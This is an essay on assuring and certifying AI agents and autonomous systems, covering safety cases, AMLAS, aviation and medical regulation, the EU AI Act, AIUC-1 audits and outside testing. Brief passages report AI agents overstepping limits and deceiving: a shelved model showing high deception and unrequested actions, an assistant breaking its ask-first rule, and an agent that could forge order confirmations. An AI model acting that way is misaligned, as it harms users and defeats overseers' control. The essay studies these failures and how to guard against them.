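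Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, clearer safety cases, written with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and they therefore object to a later proposal that AI developers produce a risk case alongside the safety case.

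The ministry's decision is a weak reason to reject that proposal. A separate document arguing that a model is unsafe could be a good way to find defeaters, if its authors do not report to the people who want to release the model. In the purchasing example, someone assigned to disprove the top claim would probably have asked about email early on.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases damages people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case requires its authors to collect evidence throughout development. Cotra likewise wants outside investigators to spend less time verifying companies' claims and more time producing new evidence. They would publish most of it, though she accepts that companies will have to redact some.

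A company can also make it harder for itself to explain away bad results. Before the 30,000 trials begin, the purchasing firm could write down what counts as a failure, which failures would stop the launch and who can overrule that decision. If a trial then ended with an unconfirmed $600 order, the manager who wanted to launch anyway would have to sign an exception.

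## Building assurance into the development of autonomous systems

The purchasing firm might never have given its AI agent an email account if, before choosing the agent's tools, it had asked how the agent could commit money. If the firm finds the problem after 2,000 payment tests, it has to redesign the system, and if it finds the problem after launch, it may have to pay for $5,000 of supplies. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of American workshops, that assurance cannot be an afterthought. Without assurance, they expected longer development, higher costs, more patches after delivery and insurance that is unaffordable or unavailable.

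### Where a learned component breaks the V-model

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a letter V. Down the left side, they turn the customer's needs into requirements for the whole system, then into a design, a specification for each component and finally code. Up the right side, they test each component against its specification, the assembled components against the design, and the whole system against its requirements. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "the robot must stop within one metre" to the code that applies the brakes, and then to the test of that code.

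In the V-model of development, the left side covers requirements and design, and the right side covers integration and testing. Assurance added at the end relies mainly on the right side. Building it in from the start also lets it influence requirements and design, when engineers can still remove a hazard cheaply.

A learned component breaks the chain from requirements to code near the bottom. Nobody can specify what a stop sign looks like in every kind of light, so developers collect labelled images, and training turns these into millions of numbers. None of those numbers corresponds to "recognise the sign in fog". A test can still show that the component fails on a foggy image, but it does not identify a line of code to correct. If the developers forgot about fog, reviewing the code and running the tests will not reveal the omission.

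### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York designed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to repair this chain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. Developers work through six stages alongside ordinary development, and each stage adds to the safety case.

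| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | Those targets | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
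| 4. Learning | The targets, development data and internal test data | A chosen model, test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model, the targets and the verification data | Evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar inputs |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the system it will join | An argument that the component still meets its safety requirements inside that system |

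*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a self-driving car's camera. The car must obey stop signs, so stage 1 sets a requirement to detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. That distance depends on the car's speed and its braking in bad conditions. The detector must also locate real signs to within 1.2 metres, and false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames.

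Stage 2 turns these requirements into a score that developers can use in training. The example uses mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of location. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when the sign is partly hidden. But a detector that found the sign in only 90% of frames and never raised a false alarm could score 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. AMLAS therefore requires a check, by expert review or simulation, that the new targets preserve the original requirements.

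In stage 3 the developers check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not use. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. In stage 4 they train many candidate models, choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms, and record why they chose it.

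Verification has to be independent of development, because a team learns little by testing a model on the same images it used to tune it. The verification data deliberately include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Testers can also increase the fog until the detector's performance falls below its target. If the car is expected to meet thicker fog than that, the developers return to an earlier stage.

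AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before release. Paterson and colleagues say large language models were not their main concern. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. The order of work in AMLAS would still help the purchasing firm, but the firm buys its language model from another company and cannot inspect the training data or choose how the model learns. It would have to rely on that company for stages 3 and 4, and do more in the other four.

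Engineers have used AMLAS on real designs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. According to the UDT conference listing for a Thales safety engineer's talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), naval developers have aligned their assurance of camera systems with AMLAS. They tighten the requirements as humans move from approving each action to supervising the system.

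### SACE and the whole system

AMLAS assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. A stop-sign detector could meet all its targets and the car could still pull away into the path of a cyclist. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the work of identifying those system requirements. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it as guidance that sits above AMLAS and accounts for the system's surroundings, including how the people and machines there interact.

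SACE has eight stages, which engineers repeat as they learn more. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to trains still at the concept stage and notes that the method is meant for complex but *known* settings. A railway fits that description much better than the open internet, where an AI agent may encounter websites that did not exist when its developers analysed the hazards.

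### Assurance cases that change with the system

A finished assurance case refers to designs, test reports and hazard analyses that engineers keep changing, and someone usually has to work out by hand which claims each change affects. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) propose storing the case as a computer model linked to those files. When an engineer changes a design, the researchers' software can find the claims that depend on it and repeat any automated checks. It can also use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test the argument's logic.

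They demonstrate this on an autonomous underwater vehicle with a mathematically verified safety controller. The assurance case can also take in data while the vehicle operates. Suppose the case relies on the vehicle never exceeding two metres per second, and a sensor records three. The software could mark every claim that depends on that limit as unsupported, without waiting for the next annual review.

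The runtime part is a prototype, and the software can follow only the links that people have made. In the factory whose camera detects workers by their body heat, new insulated jackets would trigger no warning unless someone had recorded clothing as an assumption and set up a way to report changes in it to the software. A proof about the controller covers only the mathematical model, so engineers still have to show that the real vehicle behaves like the model.

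### Four case studies and six British regulators

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what regulators want to see early in a project. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, aviation and the environment, met researchers and engineers in Manchester and discussed four case studies of inspection robots.

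| Robot | Job | Problems the assurance case must address |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot beside a railway | Looks for landslips and overgrown plants | Straying into operational areas, trespassers, collisions, theft |
| Ground robot near radioactive material | Photographs the room for inspectors | Failures with nobody there to intervene; mapping errors that lead to missed inspections |
| Two underwater robots | Photograph and grip the poles of a pier | Changing sea conditions, unreliable sensor data, accountability after a failure |
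| Drone | Finds fires and sprays them | Unsafe decisions as well as faults, people nearby, cyberattacks |

Participants wanted work on the safety case to begin while engineers were still comparing designs. It should contain a hazard analysis and a record of the alternatives considered, so that a regulator can judge whether the chosen design reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They also wanted evidence that the safety system is independent of the AI. The nuclear robot has a separate program that detects and corrects breaches of the robot's safety rules. Engineers can verify that program mathematically, which they cannot do for every decision the robot might make.

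Feedback from a one-day workshop showed a strong willingness to design for assurance from the start. This is useful evidence of what British regulators will ask for, but a group that promotes the approach ran the workshop, and nobody measured whether designing this way saves money or prevents accidents. The organisers want to publish model assurance cases for others to adapt. These would save time, although Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

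### How each change affects old evidence

AMLAS and SACE suit projects with a design phase and a launch. Companies that build AI agents may change the instructions several times a week and the model every few months. Lee and colleagues point out that a new prompt or further training can alter the risks even if the rest of the software stays the same. For the purchasing AI agent, the effects would differ with the change:

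| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Evidence that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Email trials; attempts to make the AI agent forge a confirmation | Inspection of the card block |
| Reworded instructions | Email trials | Inspection of the card block; access permissions |
| New tool, such as live chat with suppliers | The list of ways to commit money | Tests of the card block |
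| Permission to edit the firm's list of approvers | The claim that it cannot confirm its own orders | Email trials, if nothing else changes |

The last change might take an administrator ten seconds and weaken the assurance case more than a new model would. A sensible firm would therefore sort changes by the claims they affect rather than by how much code they alter. Sorting them this way also rewards good design, because once the firm moves a limit from the model into ordinary code, it need not retest that limit whenever the model changes.

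Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after each round of testing. Regulators or accredited assessors would use a second program to check the safety case, and a registry would keep approved versions. An investigator could then find out what the developer believed about the version of the system that caused an accident.

### One model update from start to finish

Suppose the firm lets its AI agent negotiate by email and uses a second AI model to hold back risky messages. The claim in the assurance case is that the agent makes at most one unauthorised commitment in 10,000 tasks. The model's developer then releases a better version.

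The firm starts with *change analysis*. It keeps the old version running and lists the claims that depend on it. The card block is unchanged. The email claim needs new evidence, and so does the second model, which has only checked writing in the old version's style.

Retesting to the same standard takes another 30,000 trials without a failure and costs about $3,000. With monthly updates, the cost is $36,000 a year, plus staff time to examine the results. The firm also needs fresh scenarios. If its engineers rewrote the AI agent's instructions after seeing it fail the old scenarios, those have become development data.

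*Staged release* exposes a small part of the business to the new version. If a firm with 100,000 such tasks a year gives the new version 5% of them for two weeks, it will handle about 190 tasks. If all of them go well, the firm can rule out only a failure rate above roughly 1 in 60. A version that fails once in 1,000 tasks, ten times the rate the firm claims, would have an 83% chance of completing all 190 without a failure. Staging therefore limits the damage from a bad version but cannot replace the trials. Governments can also use staged release to control access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.

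*Monitoring* works better if the firm counts near misses, which are more common than failures. Suppose the second model held back 4 in every 1,000 of the old version's messages. The new version then handles a quarter of the work for a month, which is about 2,080 tasks with one message each. The firm should expect about 8 held messages. If 25 are held, something has changed, even if no unauthorised order got through.

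*Rollback* means returning to the old version when a count passes a limit that the firm set in advance. The firm must keep the old version available and restore the old instructions and tools with it, because nobody has tested the old model with the new ones. Rollback cannot unsend an email in which the new version accepted a supplier's offer.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release gate

At a release gate, someone with authority must approve a system before it goes further. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the company had planned to launch the model in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what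 users had asked without checking with them.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Alice's assistant likewise combined persistence with unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an AI agent to keep trying when a website fails, but not to break into a server. Under a method like AMLAS, the developer would decide before training which obstacles the model may and may not work around, and would include examples of both in the training data.

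Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI (2025) says this committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

Developers can also check models before the final release decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding protections before outside release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for evidence gathered after release, from monitoring and serious incidents. A model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to sell it. In August, the company reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming Astra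 model might have reached that level in cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

The September decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety. It is weaker evidence that assurance shaped the model, because the problem was still there a few weeks before the planned release. Outsiders cannot tell from Jain's words what the standard was or how far the model fell short of it.

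### AI tools that draft and review assurance cases

AI might make it practical to update a safety case frequently. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with that much material may check its presentation and neglect the argument. Other researchers have already used language models to draft cases and to suggest defeaters.

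Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and asked four models to apply them to cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They scored the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes invented others or gave advice too general to use. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still needed.

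Today's models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what AI reviewers can do. The scores are also weak evidence of how many dangerous flaws a reviewer misses. A better test would be to plant flaws in a set of cases and count how many each reviewer finds. Even an excellent reviewer that saw only the document might miss the purchasing agent's email account, because the mistake was in a list of tools that looked complete. To catch the mistake, it would need access to the system's actual settings. A firm should also avoid using one model to write the case, review it and run the AI agent, because the same blind spot could then affect all three.

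### Cost, speed and whether developers can assure their own work

Complaints about the burden of assurance have some basis. AMLAS alone produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which is a lot for a startup with six engineers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new safeguards add 20% to computing overhead during development, and predicts that customers will wait longer for new AI agents. Delay can also do harm if the product would have prevented accidents or treated patients.

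Topcu and colleagues accept that excessive requirements may stifle innovation, but think that weak ones put the public at risk and that leaving out assurance costs more in the end. This is their expert judgement, not a measured result. Their argument is most convincing for systems that are hard to repair after release, such as a fleet of vehicles or a model with published weights. A company needs only minutes to withdraw an AI agent that drafts internal memos, so it can reasonably do less assurance before release and rely more on monitoring.

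Developers are best placed to do much of this work. Only they can change the training data, and they know about failed experiments that outsiders would not hear about. But they also want the product to launch. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, among the standard criticisms of assurance cases. Separate verification data and a separate test team reduce the problem, but developers and testers still report to managers who need the revenue.

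In older industries, as Yu and colleagues explain, the developer prepares the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. This division seems right for AI agents that could seriously harm strangers, because it uses the developer's knowledge without letting the developer make the final decision. By contrast, OpenAI itself controls the gate that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could also have let the model through.

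OpenAI now supports two California bills that would strengthen outside checks. SB 813 covers independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors. The standards matter because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to approve a system's launch.

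## Whether autonomous systems can be certified

Auditors need a list of requirements to check a system against, and that list is hard to write for an AI agent. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Certificates differ in what they cover.

| What the certificate covers | Example | What it leaves open |
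|---|---|---|
| A product | An aviation authority approves the design of an airliner | How airlines will fly and maintain it |
| A process | An assessor confirms that a carmaker's development methods follow the safety standard ISO 26262 | Whether a particular car is safe |
| An organisation | An auditor certifies how a company manages AI under ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company's AI systems do |
| Permission to operate within limits | American rules of 2016 let certified operators fly small drones in daylight or twilight and within sight | What the drone would do outside those limits |

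ISO, the international standards body, also has a standard for the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It should make those audits more consistent, but they still assess the company's management.

### Why aircraft software can be certified

Civil aviation has the best-known method for approving software as part of a product. Its main standard, DO-178C, grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (the loss of the aircraft) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent of the developer must check 30 of them.

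Many of these objectives concern tracing. As in the V-model, developers link each requirement to its code and tests. They also record the links in reverse, so that an assessor can start from a piece of code and find the requirement it serves. Developers have to justify or remove code that serves no requirement.

The tests come from the requirements too. For level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program should raise the wing spoilers only when the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttle is idle, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true and one with each false in turn. If the tests never reach some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

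DO-178C relies on complete requirements and traceable code rather than a measured failure rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take some three billion hours without a failure.

### What learning and open settings take away

A neural network could pass these coverage checks even if it could not recognise a runway, because the code that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition, and a few images will exercise nearly all of that code. As with the stop-sign detector, nobody can trace what the network has learned back to a requirement.

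In open settings, problems begin earlier, when engineers set the requirements. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life. Like SACE, this approach suits a railway much better than the open internet. If the system also learns after approval, its own behaviour becomes another source of new hazards.

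The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes a partial substitute for cases where developers cannot trace requirements to code. Under this approach, called "learning assurance", developers justify their data, training and tests instead. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act without human oversight.

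### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, so that assessors can use different methods for each.

| Layer | What it decides | Example from an unmanned aircraft | How assessors could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Immediate responses to the surroundings | Holding course in a gust | Tests, simulation and mathematical analysis of the controls |
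| Rules | What to do in normal situations | Giving way to another aircraft | Model checking, and monitoring in flight |
| Principles | What to do when no rule fits, or when a rule should give way | Entering a forbidden but empty area to avoid crashing on a town | Checking explicit priorities, or trying difficult scenarios |

In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. It either confirms that none breaks a rule or produces the steps that lead to a breach. Researchers have used it to check an unmanned aircraft's decision program against some of the rules of the air. The result depends on the accuracy of the model, so a proof based on a model that leaves out sensor errors may not hold in fog. Monitoring checks the real aircraft, but it detects a breach only as it happens, which is too late to prevent a collision.

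The principles layer was the least developed. Researchers had built a prototype that ranked possible outcomes by how bad they were, and verified that its choices followed the ranking. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for applying ordinary software testing to this layer.

The division is useful because a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car may speed because a perception fault made it misread the limit, or it may speed, perhaps rightly, because it has concluded that this is the only way to avoid a crash. An assessor can check that reasoning if the designers have kept it separate and explicit.

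Some systems can do without a principles layer. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck can switch itself off. When the paper appeared, Nuremberg's driverless underground trains had run for more than a decade without an accident, on tracks where obstacles are rare. If designers can simplify the setting or give the system a safe way to stop, the certifier has far fewer judgements to assess.

### Gaps in the standards

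Fisher and colleagues found that most standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. The standards were also written in ordinary language for people to interpret, and the software available in 2020 could not reliably turn them into rules precise enough for a model checker. Building a model from recordings of the system at work did not solve the problem, because such a model covers only situations that have already occurred.

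Standards also rely on human abilities without stating them. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, since any pilot would notice if one came off. Software needs a sensor or an explicit instruction to detect this. A rule that only forbids accidents is also incomplete. An air traffic control program could prevent every collision by grounding every flight, so the standard must also specify how much traffic the program has to handle.

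Researchers have suggested that certification start with the licence a human needs for the same job. Examiners would have to change the tests, because a program can store the rules of the air without being able to apply them. They would also have to test for qualities they assume in humans, such as common sense and the wish to stay alive.

### What has changed since 2020

Language models have made the three layers harder to separate. Alice's assistant had a rule to ask before sensitive steps but decided that a full class justified breaking it. The same model handled both the rule and the exception, so an assessor would have had no separate rules component to verify.

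Developers can still put a rules layer outside the model. Fisher and colleagues recommended this for personal assistants. They suggested a monitor that blocks payments above a threshold, much as the purchasing firm's card block does. They rated the potential harm from such assistants as low to medium, which looks too optimistic after the break-ins of 2026.

Some of the gaps have narrowed. Language models have become much better at translating written standards into precise rules, although someone still has to check the translation. Assessors may also get better evidence from systems in use. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-verified records of what an AI agent does as it runs (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Such records could help to show that the version in use is the one the assessor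 examined, but they cannot show that its next decision will be a good one.

A certifier can therefore establish a good deal about the safety of an autonomous system that has a narrow job, a limited setting and hard controls in ordinary code. No one can currently produce nearly enough evidence to certify that a general-purpose assistant is safe wherever its user chooses to use it.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

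The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. Outside bodies carry it out for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval. For most other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Providers that fail to do this face penalties, but no independent body certifies the system. An AI agent that buys office supplies would normally not count as high-risk, so it would not need a conformity assessment.

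The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard* that the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The standards for testing the systems themselves are not yet available.

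The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which does not bring the same legal presumption.

### NIST and AIUC-1

The United States has no equivalent requirement for AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The announcement does not mention certificates. By late October the agency had developed general principles for identifying AI agents, introduced in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's standards to influence what buyers and financial supervisors demand, so companies may have to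 follow them even though no law requires it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025, with more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. It covers risks specific to AI agents, including unauthorised actions and instructions hidden in the material they read. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, auditors review the code, settings and logs of the system in use, and the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year.

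These tests make AIUC-1 more informative about an AI agent than a certificate for the vendor's management. But the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses which AI agent to submit, and with which tools and data (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). If the purchasing firm's vendor had had its product certified without an email account, the certificate would have been accurate but would not have covered the one tool that could break the spending limit. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

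The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified AI agents. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad products. That is a real incentive, but it applies only to losses the policies cover, and a serious loss might come years after the fee is paid.

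AIUC-1 is nevertheless gaining recognition. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the usual security report on companies that handle other firms' data, so buyers will probably take its involvement seriously.

### Approving changes in advance

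A certificate for one version of a system loses value with each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve planned software updates in advance. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

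For example, a program that finds bleeding on brain scans might come with a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test images. A version that passed could go to hospitals immediately. A version that also recommended treatment would need a new application, because it would have a different purpose.

The method becomes less reliable when a manufacturer can make repeated attempts. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is too weak, and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images.

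Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a system that continues to learn after sale does not need another assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. Both rules suit products whose purpose stays the same. A plan for a purchasing AI agent could allow new wording in its instructions but not new tools. A plan for a general assistant would be much harder to write because its users keep finding new uses for it.

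### Utah's acne prescriptions

Regulators can also begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

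This permits operation within limits, which probably protect patients more than the stages do. A run of 500 patients without a serious mistake would rule out only serious-mistake rates above about 1 in 170. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, but 500 patients would be far too few for drugs that can kill.

The early stages are more useful for counting how often the physician disagrees with the system. If the physician changes 12 of the first 100 prescriptions, Utah will have learned something important before anyone is hurt. Supervision should loosen only if that count is low, not just because the system has handled enough patients. The count also means little if the physician starts approving prescriptions out of habit.

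### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators rarely have enough experts to check everything themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but left it dependent on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained,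 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported perceiving possible undue pressure.

MCAS did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong because they relied on one sensor and on pilots reacting within seconds to a failure many had never heard of. Tracing code to its requirements does not protect against that kind of mistake. An independent assessor who knew about the change and questioned the assumptions might have caught it.

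Regulators will be even more tempted to delegate the certification of AI, because developers have most of the expertise and all of the training records. The 737 MAX suggests that if regulators delegate some of this work, they should still review the newest and most dangerous features themselves, and review them again when a developer changes one. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can manoeuvre an aircraft without input from the pilot.

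### Who gains from certification

Most buyers cannot test an AI agent properly. If 200 customers each spent $20,000 examining the same product, they would spend $4 million on work that a single $100,000 audit could largely replace. Compulsory certification also sets a minimum standard, so a careful vendor does not lose sales to a cheaper one that skipped the tests. Voluntary schemes such as AIUC-1 can provide some of these benefits. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop AIUC-1, recommends it to companies whose customers want proof that the company controls its AI.

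The same $100,000 is a fifth of the revenue of a startup that earns $500,000 a year, but negligible for a large company. The EU's 2026 amendments simplify some duties for smaller organisations (ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*). That helps them compete, but a small company's AI agent can break into a server as easily as a large one's. It would be better to scale the requirements to what the system can do than to the size of the company that sells it.

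Certification can also keep practice from improving. Once a standard names a test, vendors have little reason to develop a better one, and the standard may be out of date before the committee finishes it. AIUC reduces this problem by revising its standard every quarter, though buyers then have to find out which edition a certificate refers to. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the requirements. The delay means companies don't have to comply before the standards exist, but it doesn't make the requirements easier to meet in 2027.

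The most serious danger of certification is false reassurance. A bad certificate can be worse than none because a busy manager who sees it may assume that somebody else has already asked the difficult questions.

### Amodei, Sacks and outside testing

The argument about large firms is now central to American policy. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for companies that train the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including how they test their safeguards and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

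Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who prefers existing liability law to new rules, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some people who do not oppose regulation are also suspicious of the company. In September, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

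Sacks's objection is weaker against outside testing than against a general licence to develop AI, because testing that applied only to the most advanced models would cost a startup nothing until it trained one. Regulatory capture is more likely to come from how the testing is set up, for instance if the leading companies write the tests around their own methods or choose testers who depend on them for work. Congress could reduce that risk by having a public body assign the testers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Relying on liability alone would not avoid the problem, since a court in a negligence case would still have to decide what a reasonable developer should have tested.

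Outside testing also differs from certification, because a tester can report findings without passing or failing the model. If the government is to block training, somebody must decide which findings are bad enough to justify it. METR's October review of Anthropic accepted the company's conclusion but not much of its argument, so it would have been hard to turn into a pass or a fail.

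## Self-driving vehicles: safety approval and liability in one scheme

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself, and a named company is responsible for each authorised vehicle. The Act is the most developed attempt to design engineering approval and legal responsibility together, but most of it is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

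### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the *self-driving test* if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the road in order to intervene. A driver-assistance system that needs supervision therefore fails the test. The test also depends on location and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways but not for city streets.

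A vehicle travels legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a *traffic infraction*, which is anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human were in control. Officials must assume that nobody could prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so they can decide that a car ran a red light without considering intent. Questions of intent make American hacking law hard to apply to AI agents.

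The transport secretary must consult a statement of safety principles when judging safety, and cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The Act requires the principles to be designed to achieve a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the vehicle's design limits. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

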